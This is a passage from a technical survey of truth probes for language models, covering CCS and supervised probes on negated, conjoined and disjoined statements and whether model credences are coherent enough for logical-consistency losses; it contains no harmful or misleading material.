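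Using all four texts also excludes probes that detect a single word. A probe that detects "not" gives "S. Yes" and "S. No" the same output, which violates the ordinary consistency term. A probe that detects "Yes" marks both S and its negation as true, which violates the new term. But a probe that detects a combination of the two words can satisfy both terms. It outputs 1 for affirmative sentences with "Yes" and negated sentences with "No", so it marks every affirmative sentence as true. Subtracting a separate average for each of the four kinds of text would prevent a linear probe from detecting this combination.

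The same comparison could help to choose a layer without labels, since a probe that gets negated statements backwards has a large error on it. Schouten and colleagues hold that a probe with incoherent outputs has failed to reveal a belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, probes could read the truth of negated statements a few layers after getting them backwards, so a failure in one layer is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

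If a feature tracks truth in some statements and its opposite in others, comparing a statement with its negation can reveal this only when the two differ in whatever causes the reversal. On the forum, a reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the general direction might be a mixture that includes a feature such as the exclusive or of "true" and "in French". Bürger replied that he could not rule this out, although the direction had worked on new subjects, new types of statement and different punctuation. A feature that matched truth in English and reversed it in French would satisfy the law of negation in both languages, because a sentence and its negation are in the same language. Only a constraint between a sentence and its translation would reveal the reversal.

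Any further law that contains "not" has the same problem. Suppose a probe handles "and" correctly but reads "A and not B" as "A and B". Additivity, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), then becomes 1 = 1 + 1 if A and B are both true, and 1 = 0 + 0 if only A is true. The squared error is 1 in both cases, even though the probe is right about every sentence without "not". The sum rule and the bounds on "and" contain no negation, so a researcher could still use them in a layer where "not" is unreliable, but not to detect that unreliability.

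## Do truth probes work on statements joined by "and" and "or"?

The sum rule and the bounds on "and" avoid the trouble with "not", but they are useful only if a probe can detect whether a compound statement is true. This is hard for "or", because one part of a true "or" statement can be false. Experiments with CCS and with supervised probes both suggest that "and" causes few problems and "or" causes more.

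### CCS on pairs of answers

One researcher ran about 500 evaluations of CCS on compound sentences and described them in a forum post. The answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Each question has several correct and incorrect answers, and the researcher joined two of them with "and" or "or". The prompt gave worked examples, asked whether the correct answer was both the first answer and the second, and ended in "True" or "False". These two endings formed the contrast pair. There were about 1,600 examples of each type, half of them correct.

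The probes read activations from a middle layer of Llama 2 70B (layer 40 of 80) and of Llama 3 70B. The table shows the percentage of sentences each probe classified correctly and the spread across runs. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on labeled sentences of the same type as the test sentences.

| Model | Training data | Simple answers | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
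| Llama 2 | Simple answers | 75.9 ± 6.0 | 74.8 ± 5.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Llama 2 | "And" | 60.5 ± 7.9 | 61.7 ± 7.1 | 56.4 ± 4.6 |
| Llama 2 | "Or" | 71.9 ± 7.5 | 67.4 ± 4.6 | 61.5 ± 6.6 |
| Llama 2 | All three | 70.7 ± 8.4 | 64.4 ± 8.3 | 58.6 ± 6.0 |
| Llama 2 | None (random probe) | 60.2 ± 6.0 | 58.4 ± 5.8 | 56.4 ± 4.4 |
| Llama 2 | Same type, with labels | 97.9 ± 0.3 | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 97.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 | Simple answers | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 75.0 ± 3.1 | 61.0 ± 2.7 |
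| Llama 3 | "And" | 74.3 ± 2.6 | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 57.9 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 3 | "Or" | 74.1 ± 2.6 | 75.6 ± 1.5 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 3 | All three | 75.7 ± 2.7 | 75.6 ± 3.5 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| Llama 3 | None (random probe) | 65.4 ± 4.8 | 57.3 ± 5.0 | 55.1 ± 5.3 |
| Llama 3 | Same type, with labels | 97.7 ± 0.4 | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 96.9 ± 0.2 |

On Llama 3, the choice of training data hardly affects accuracy. Every CCS probe is right about three quarters of the time on simple answers and on "and", and about 60 percent of the time on "or". Random probes average more than 50 percent on balanced data, presumably because the researcher scored each probe using whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. The probes trained on "or" therefore beat the random probes' average on "or" by only about five points, which is roughly the spread of the random probes. Each CCS figure for Llama 3 comes from six runs, compared with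 12 or 34 for Llama 2.

The researcher concluded that probes on Llama 2 are unlikely to transfer between simple and compound sentences. The table supports this for probes trained on "and" sentences, but not for probes trained on simple answers, which scored 74.8 percent on "and" sentences. Probes trained on "and" sentences scored only 61.7 percent on them. So the activations for "and" sentences contained a usable direction, but CCS usually failed to find it when trained only on those sentences.

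The researcher also counted the questions on which a probe classified every sample correctly. On Llama 2, probes trained on "and" statements got an average of 36 percent of the questions fully right that probes trained on simple answers did, and probes trained on "or" statements got 32 percent. On Llama 3, the averages were 78 and 51 percent, but with spreads of 31 and 43 points. The researcher attributes these results to CCS finding a different arbitrary feature each time.

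The post does not say whether the supervised scores of about 97 percent come from held-out questions, so they may not show that the activations contain much more than CCS found. An activation in these models has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of 1,600 examples. Even a held-out test could be too easy if answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test sets. The answers also differ in style. A reader of *How well do truth probes generalise*, a forum report that uses TruthfulQA, complained about doubtful labels and gave examples in which one option was "I have no comment." A supervised probe can learn that such evasions usually count as correct, without evaluating any claim.

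No term in the loss linked a compound to its parts. Each contrast pair came from a single compound, so a probe could accept two answers and reject their conjunction without being penalized. The experiment therefore tested whether CCS finds truth in compound sentences, but did not test whether logical constraints would help it. The researcher suggested adding the product-rule loss in later work.

The researcher also expected a model to be as certain of a compound statement as of its parts, which the laws of probability do not require. If two answers each have a credence of 0.9, their conjunction can have any credence from 0.8 to 0.9, so a lower credence in the conjunction than in either answer can be correct. Their disjunction can have any credence from 0.9 to 1.

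### Supervised probes trained on simple statements

Supervised probes show more clearly what the activations contain, because the labels specify which feature to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe on statements about six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical element symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries and the meanings of Spanish words. Two of the probes were ordinary linear classifiers, one used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and one was a small neural network.

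The researchers measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement gets the higher output in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, a probe with no information scores 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0.

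To test negation, the researchers trained each probe on one topic's affirmative statements and tested it on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the kind of probe made little difference. The researchers concluded that when probes fail on "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann had found, the cause is the language model rather than the probing method. They also expected separate truth and polarity directions, as in *Truth is Universal*, to matter less for more capable models.

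This conclusion may depend on the choice of layer. They probed each model only at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found that the general and reversing directions were about equally strong at layer 12, and that the general direction was stronger in later layers. Some of the failures on negation might therefore have disappeared if the probes had been applied a few layers later.

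For the test on compounds, the researchers trained the probes on more varied data, using both affirmative and negated atomic statements from all six topics. They then tested the probes on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative statements. For Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe scored above 0.5 on both connectives, though they did notably better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. Scores tended to rise with the model's capability, and probes on Mistral-7B, from a different family, also passed for both connectives.

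Passing the test for compounds means little, because the threshold is an AUROC of only 0.5. A probe that scored 0.55 would pass, although it would rank a false statement above a true one 45 percent of the time. In a control experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four probes on its activations for the statements about animals. Three of the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.52, but the fourth scored 0.58, which would count as success on an untrained model. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0.

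More recent results for "and" are stronger. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about cities and found that it transferred well to sentences that joined two such statements with "and", such as one about Paris and one about Dortmund. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 across simple, negated and conjoined statements about cities. When the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, the average was 1.0.

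However, probes may not work well on statements with many more than two parts. They could read the truth of "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" as easily as that of a conjunction, and Poulis and colleagues think the model simply checked both facts. With lists of three cities, even probes trained on the counting task itself began to do worse. Counting is different from joining statements with "and", but the result suggests that probes may also struggle with long conjunctions, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to use them to tell truth from majority opinion. Poulis and colleagues did not test "or".

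### A high score does not require reading the connective

When researchers score "and" and "or" sentences separately, a probe can do well without using the connective. A probe that only counts how many of a sentence's two parts are true would rank every true sentence above every false one within each type. True conjunctions have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true disjunctions have at least one and false ones have none.

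How well other shortcuts do depends on the mix of sentences. Marks and Tegmark built their compounds so that half of each type are true and the truth of one part reveals nothing about the other. For "and", each part is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71. For "or", the probability is 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29. A thousand sentences of each type would then contain on average:

| | Both parts true | One part true | Neither part true |
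|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 500 | 414 | 86 |
| "Or" | 86 | 414 | 500 |

The next table gives the AUROC of several features on this mix, assuming that each feature is free of noise.

| Feature | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the whole sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of true parts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truth of the second part only | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Truth, with "or" read as "one but not both" | 1.00 | 0.91 |
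| Absence of any false part | 1.00 | 0.59 |

A probe that ignores the first half of every sentence reaches 0.79, far above the threshold of 0.5. Pooling the two types of sentence would not expose the counting feature either, since its score would fall only to 0.91. A better test is to join the same two statements, one true and one false, first with "and" and then with "or". Only the "or" sentence is true, but both contain one true statement, so a probe that relies on the count could do no better than chance.

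### Why would "or" be harder than "and"?

Several experiments have found a difference between "and" and "or". *How well do truth probes generalise* trained probes on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat and tested them on one another's data. Probes trained on conjunctions about cities generalised unexpectedly well. In the comments, one of the two creators of the city datasets wrote that the disjunctions had never transferred well to or from other data, and that he did not know why.

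The forum post on CCS blamed the ambiguity of "or". When A and B are both true, "A or B" is true on the inclusive reading, which logicians use, and false on the exclusive reading. Someone who knows that Ana speaks both Spanish and French would normally say "and", so "Ana speaks Spanish or French" suggests that she doesn't speak both. The speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding "or both", which is a reason to think that listeners infer it from the choice of words and that it isn't part of the sentence's meaning. Language models seem to draw similar inferences. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) gave them the same tasks as human participants and found that the best models' inferences from sentences with "or" mostly matched people's.

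The templates may encourage the exclusive reading of "or". Marks and Tegmark used the template "It is the case either that … or that …", and adults often take "either … or" to exclude "both". The prompts in the CCS experiment contained the phrase "the correct answer" to a question, which suggests that there is only one.

Even so, an exclusive reading affects only disjunctions with two true parts. In the mix that Marks and Tegmark used, these are 86 out of every 1,000, so a probe that perfectly tracked the exclusive reading would still have an AUROC of 0.91. In the CCS experiment, accuracy on Llama 3 fell from about 75 percent on "and" to 60 on "or". Suppose the probe was right 75 percent of the time about whichever reading the model adopted. If a share e of the "or" sentences had two true parts and the model always chose the exclusive reading, the probe's accuracy would be

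0.75(1 − e) + 0.25e = 0.75 − 0.5e

This equals 0.60 when e is 0.30. Since half of the disjunctions were true, three fifths of the true ones would need to have two true parts. That is possible because TruthfulQA lists several correct answers to each question, but the post does not report the actual proportion.

An imbalance between true and false statements doesn't explain why probes do worse on "or" than on "and" in either the CCS experiment or *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Unless researchers balance the data, most disjunctions are true and most conjunctions are false, so a probe whose threshold suits a different mix could look worse on "or". But this would make "and" harder as well, and the CCS experiment balanced both types. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold or on the share of true statements.

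But balancing changes which cases the probe has to separate. In the mix above, 83 percent of true disjunctions contain a falsehood. If the probe's direction partly measures whether the text contains anything false, it will rank conjunctions almost perfectly and disjunctions poorly. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, with an AUROC of 1.00 for "and" and 0.59 for "or". No experiment has tested this explanation, but it predicts the observed difference without assuming that the model processes "or" incorrectly. The oddness of true disjunctions that contain a falsehood could also help explain the difference. Few people would write "The city of Paris is in France or the city of Lima is in Japan", so a feature that tracks whether a sensible writer would make a claim might give this sentence a low score even though it is true.

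The probe's errors should be concentrated on disjunctions with two true parts if the model treats "or" as exclusive, and on disjunctions with one true part if the probe reacts to any falsehood. Researchers could test these explanations by sorting their existing results by the number of true parts.

The model may also not have worked out the truth of the disjunction by the probed layer. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than simple statements did, and they suggest that models build up their understanding of a text step by step. Disjunctions might take even more layers. Both the CCS experiment and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used one layer per model for every type of sentence, so they could have missed this. If the supervised score of 97 percent on "or" came from held-out questions, the truth of disjunctions was already readable at the layer used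 for CCS, and late computation cannot explain the failure there. Until we know whether it did, this explanation remains open. Training a supervised probe at every layer, with all sentences about a given question on the same side of the train-test split, would settle whether the truth of disjunctions becomes readable only in later layers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* took disjunctions from earlier work that used pronouns for some subjects, while the conjunctions repeated the subjects in full. The researchers restored the subjects before testing, so the pronouns cannot have caused the gap in the results, but could affect comparisons based on the original sentences.

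### Ranking compounds is not the same as coherence

Even if a probe ranks every true compound above every false one, the probabilities it gives compounds can be inconsistent with those it gives their parts. The counting feature is an example. Suppose its reading before the sigmoid is 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one, and its reading for a compound is the sum of the readings for the parts. The next table shows the outputs and the range that the laws of probability allow for each compound.

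| | A | B | "A and B" | Allowed | "A or B" | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88–1 |
| Only A true | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0–0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88–1 |
| Neither true | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0–0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12–0.24 |

The AUROC is 1 for both connectives, but four of the six outputs for compounds lie outside the allowed range. When only A is true, the probability is 0.38 too high for the conjunction and 0.38 too low for the disjunction. A loss built from the bounds would penalise these errors, but AUROC does not detect them because it compares conjunctions only with conjunctions and disjunctions only with disjunctions.

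Coherence does not guarantee a good ranking either. A probe that detects only the connective can be perfectly coherent, but its AUROC is 0.5 on each type of sentence because it gives every sentence of that type the same output. Schouten and colleagues require coherent outputs before they credit a probe with revealing a belief. The counting probe fails this test despite its perfect rankings, while the connective detector passes even though it contains no information about the world.

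Calibration on each type of sentence would not make a probe's probabilities consistent across types. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for every true atomic statement, 0 for every false one and 0.25 for every conjunction. If a quarter of the conjunctions are true, it is perfectly calibrated on both types, but it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.25 even when A has a probability of 0. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* measured calibration when it applied the probes to question answering, but not on compounds. It found that calibration can get worse as ranking improves, which happened for logistic regression on two sets of questions when worked examples were added to the prompt.

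Another design avoids the disagreement by computing the compound's score from the scores of its parts. In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to score simple claims from a model's activations, such as that Gordon is a German Shepherd. For a sentence that adds "and Gordon lives in a domestic environment", the networks score each claim, and a formula from fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, combines the scores. This is useful for finding where in a model the information about each claim appears. But because the formula guarantees that the score for "and" fits the scores of its parts, that fit can't serve as evidence about the model or as a training signal.

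To test coherence, a researcher has to compare a probe's outputs for A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" within each group. The supervised experiments already produced most of these outputs. Fitting one scale and constant on atomic statements, then applying them to every type of sentence, would correct a probe that is merely over- or underconfident. Fitting a separate constant for each connective would be a mistake, because it would let the counting probe pass. With a high enough threshold for "and" and a low enough one for "or", the counting probe's outputs follow the truth tables almost exactly, but the researcher would have supplied the meaning of the connectives that the test was supposed to find in the model.

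## Are a model's own probabilities coherent enough to be found this way?

Adding any logical law to a probe's loss assumes that the model's credences obey that law better than rival features do. If the credences break the law, a strict constraint penalises the feature the researcher is looking for, and the probe may instead select a rival whose probabilities are more coherent.

### A fiction with a lower loss than the belief

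Let A be "Lima is larger than Bogotá" and B be "Lima is older than Bogotá". Suppose a model assigns high credence to both, but its credences in conjunctions are too high. Suppose it also represents a story in which Lima is a small, recent town, and its credences about the story are coherent. The confidence term below is the squared distance of a credence from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, averaged over A and B.

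| | A | B | "A and B" | "A and not B" | Additivity error, squared | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own credences | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| Credences about the story | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

If both features also obey the law of negation, CCS cannot distinguish them. Requiring additivity as well favours the story feature, because the model gives "A and B" a credence of 0.75 when its other credences require 0.55.

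The model doesn't need to be perfectly coherent for additivity to help. With credences of 0.95 in A and 0.90 in B and the same additivity error, the belief's total loss would be about 0.046, which is lower than the simulation's. The model might also overrate conjunctions in stories, in which case both features would incur the same penalty. Additivity's usefulness therefore depends on whether the model's own credences are less coherent than its simulations. Recent studies address only part of this question, by measuring how coherent the probabilities in a model's output are.

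### Measuring incoherence with bets

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a test based on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The test treats each credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and assumes the model will buy or sell at that price. De Finetti proved that the credences are coherent exactly when no combination of trades guarantees the model a loss.

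In the example, a bettor buys a ticket on A for 0.80 and sells the model tickets on "A and B" and "A and not B" for 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00. If A is true, the bettor collects 1 and pays out 1. If A is false, no ticket pays. The bettor gains 0.20 either way, or about 0.067 per ticket.

The test finds the most profitable combination by solving

L = max over stakes b of [ min over truth assignments of Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

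Here pᵢ is the credence in statement i, tᵢ is 1 if the truth assignment makes it true and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake means selling. L is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. Finding L is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. L is also the smallest amount for which the credences can be made coherent by moving each one by no more than that amount. In this example, L is about 0.067, and one nearby coherent set is 0.867 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.683 for "A and B" and 0.183 for "A and not B".

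Like the distance to the nearest coherent credences, the test covers every law at once, but it is practical only for small or closely related sets of statements. Andrews reports no measurements with the test. He recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because probabilities stated in different roles need not agree. A coherent result would then describe the role's credences, which may differ from the model's own.

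### Coherence of next-word probabilities

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pre-trained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Their test suite, ProbCT, uses the probability of a single next word, such as "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a". Even a good continuation may have a low probability because many words could follow, so the researchers scaled up its odds according to how many continuations seem plausible.

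They then calculate the probability that the predictions satisfy a logical rule, treating the predictions as independent, as semantic loss does. A model passes an example if this probability is higher than it would be with every prediction at 0.5. The table gives the percentage of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family pass.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive locations |
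|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

Not every failure is a violation of probability theory:

- Negation. A model passes when one of the two probabilities is above 0.5 and the other below. Coherent credences always meet this condition unless both are exactly 0.5, so the failures are real violations. No model passed more than 23.1 percent of these examples.
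- Implication. "A Golden Retriever is a dog" implies "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". A model can fail only if the first probability is higher than the second or both are 0.5, so these failures are also real.
- Transitivity. If "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "Every dog is a mammal" each have a credence of 0.8, "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" can coherently have 0.6. The rule then has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.744, which is below the threshold of 0.875, so a coherent model fails.
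- Exclusivity. The rule requires exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" to be true. A model that didn't know where Paris is could coherently give them 0.2 and 0.1, but it would fail.

Larger models did worse on implication and transitivity. In the Gemma-3 family, the smallest model gave the general statement a probability that was on average 0.17 higher than that of the specific one, while the 12-billion-parameter model gave it a probability 0.24 lower. Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners. People probably write "A Golden Retriever is a dog" more often than "A Golden Retriever is a mammal", so a better predictor of text should favour "dog". ProbCT therefore shows that next-word probabilities are incoherent as credences, but it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are incoherent.

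### Coherence of answers to linked questions

Asking for a judgement about a whole statement avoids part of this problem. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The test used 100 sentence pairs and 60 biomedical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For the sentence pairs, the labels were "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction".

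For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The prompt defined the labels and said that exactly one was correct, so the models did not have to work out how the questions were related. The next table shows the average error size for each law, where X, Y and Z are the three labels. Qwen's probabilities come from the first word of its answer, "yes" or "no".

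| Law | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| P(Y) is at most P(not X) and P(Y or Z) | 0.013 | 0.033 |

Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. Qwen underrated "Y or Z" even more than "not X", so the word "not" was not the main cause of the low probability. Jev had the opposite bias on single labels. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, compared with 0.71 for Qwen.

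A belief feature with Qwen's errors would have an average CCS consistency term of at least 0.293² ≈ 0.086. Normalisation might remove some of this, since most of the error was in the same direction. But the error was 0.477 for "entailment" and about 0.11 for labels such as "contradiction", so a single correction would not suit every label. The study used only one wording for each type of question, and some of the error may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Even Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average.

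An analogue of the connective detector can pass this test too. Li and colleagues point out that a system that always assigned probability 1/3 to single labels and 2/3 to their complements would satisfy every law.

Errors on negation are widespread in other models too. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it would not happen. The two answers should sum to 100 percent, but the average sum ranged from 92.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 percent for GLM-4.7-flash, and it was above 100 for 14 of the models. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, so the models could report a given number correctly but were inconsistent when they had to estimate one.

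### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B on questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three laws:

- Normalisation: an event and its complement have probabilities that sum to one.
- Monotonicity: of six nested events, a narrower one is never more probable than a wider one.
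- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event have the same probability.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers violated the probability law in over half of the scenarios for most combinations of model and law. Gemini gave a probability of 35 percent to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and 88 percent to no such action by then. It also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75 percent of the Donbas than to Russia controlling at least 70 percent.

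These rates reveal little about the size of the errors, because any deviation counted. The models' answers also had some randomness, and one reversal among six thresholds counted as a violation. Some of the supposedly equivalent questions were not quite equivalent. Qwen assigned a probability of 70 percent to courts blocking restrictions on postal ballots and 60 percent to courts striking them down. This counted as a violation, even though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

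When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws but lack a lasting representation that keeps their answers consistent across conversations.

That conclusion matters for probes because CCS processes each text on its own, as in the separate conversations. If a model is coherent only when its earlier answers are in context, there may be no coherent set of credences to find in activations from isolated sentences. Putting related sentences in one context might help, but the model could make a fiction coherent in the same way.

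### Which laws do models break most?

Models seem to do worst on equations that link a statement to its complement or to a full set of alternatives. Every model in ProbCT had its lowest or second-lowest pass rate on negation, and every model in *OptimismBench* had a significant bias on it. In *Beyond Calibration*, errors on these equations were several times larger than errors on the inequality.

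Models do better on the bounds for "and". Five of the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts in 0 to 10 percent of cases. These bounds are inequalities, though, which are easier to satisfy than equations because they allow a range of values. When evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, the same models moved their probabilities in the wrong direction in 27 to 47 percent of cases.

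CCS therefore depends on the law of negation, one of the laws that model outputs violate most. The belief feature is more likely to satisfy the bounds on "and", but those bounds also rule out fewer other features. These results may not hold for the strongest models, since Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the law of negation almost perfectly.

### Why outputs are indirect evidence about activations

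A probe reads a model's activations, and the model's output can differ from any credence they contain. Li and colleagues obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the probabilities of its first word and by asking it to state them as numbers. The average error on negation was 0.293 with first-word probabilities and 0.122 with stated probabilities, and its usual direction reversed. With first-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With stated probabilities, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. At least some of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

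Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a violation can occur either because the model's beliefs are incoherent or because the measurement doesn't reflect them faithfully. They compared three measurements on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using two-step questions. Telling the model the correct answer to the first step should make the question easier.

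Measured by the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model's confidence fell after the hint on 31.0 percent of questions. Its stated numerical confidence fell on only 4.9 percent, but the stated numbers were nearly always close to 1, so they looked coherent because they hardly varied. Coherent outputs therefore don't prove that the activations are coherent, any more than incoherent outputs prove that they aren't.

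The 31.0 percent probably includes some coherent answers. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and the model is confident that Ana directed it and has learned where she was born. If the prompt includes the statement that Ben was the director, and the model has learned little about Ben, it should be less confident in its answer.

Other evidence suggests that a model's outputs are a better guide to its beliefs when the model is more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single underlying belief from many of a model's responses to a case. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it was a much poorer guide in weak models. Because the inferred belief also comes from outputs, the study cannot show whether the activations contain a matching feature.

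Evidence from activations is more encouraging but limited. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction requires a probability for each state, updated by Bayes' rule after every symbol. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), linear probes recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, so a network can encode coherent probabilities when its task requires them. But these probes were trained on the correct probabilities, and predicting human text may not require as much coherence. Dies and colleagues read near-coherent probabilities from language models, but they also used supervised probes, whose labels were coherent by construction.

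### Is coherence too expensive to compute?

Farquhar and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the premise. They point out that computing Bayesian probabilities, even approximately, is at least NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time.

Coherent credences are hard to compute for long compound statements. A coherent credence in a statement must be zero if no truth assignment makes it true, and finding out whether one does is a standard NP-hard problem. Allowing small errors doesn't solve this, because some conditional probabilities are either zero or almost one depending on whether such an assignment exists.

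The objection about computation applies to coherence over all the statements a model could evaluate, but a loss requires coherence only on the sentences in the dataset. Hänni and colleagues suggested using a small, curated set of sentences to avoid ambiguity, which also answers this objection. Two atomic statements have only four truth assignments, and recognizing that "A and B" implies A doesn't require solving a hard problem.

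Credences can be coherent within every small set of claims but contradictory across a larger set. Suppose a model gives A, B and C a credence of 0.5 each, and is certain that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. The credences are coherent for each pair, but the three "exactly one" conditions cannot all hold. A researcher who tests only pairs would still accept a feature that encodes these credences. Such a test can accept the model's actual beliefs even if they are not coherent everywhere, but it can accept rival features for the same reason.

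The reply also does not explain the measured failures. The questions in *Beyond Calibration* had three labels and stated how they were related, so computational difficulty can hardly be why Qwen's probabilities summed to 0.71. A curated set would have to avoid the statements and laws that a model handles badly, as well as those that are hard to compute.

Jev's probabilities were most coherent under negation when it was confident. Its average error was 0.018 when its probability for a label was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and 0.142 when it was within 0.2 of one half. Qwen's first-word probabilities were no more coherent when it was confident. If a model's activations behave like Jev's outputs, its belief will satisfy the constraints best on well-known facts. But the questions that best separate belief from the other features a probe might find are contested or unanswerable, and the model's credences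 are likely to be least coherent on those questions.

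## What happened when probes were trained with more than negation?

Training a probe with a richer loss is the direct way to find out whether a model's credences are coherent enough for it. No published work seems to train a probe on the full set of laws for "not", "and", "or" and conditional probability. Several projects have added one constraint to CCS or replaced negation with a different law, and most of these changes made little measurable difference. The clearest gains came from a rule about rival answers to the same question, but the methods that used it search for labels instead of training a probe.

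### Conjunctions and paraphrases

In the workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Ordinary CCS needs labels only to choose the probe's sign, and the laws for "and" can settle the sign without them. If conjunctions are used only to choose the sign, the probe's direction is otherwise unchanged, so a probe that had picked up a character's opinion would still measure that opinion.

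EleutherAI, a research group, began a project in spring 2023 to make CCS more robust. The resulting method, VINC-S, adds the law that equivalent statements have equal credences, by requiring paraphrases to agree. The researchers write several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. Let m⁺ be the average reading of a statement's paraphrases along some direction, and m⁻ the average for its negation. The method looks for the direction that maximises

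α[Var(m⁺) + Var(m⁻)] − 2γ Cov(m⁺, m⁻) − βV + σS

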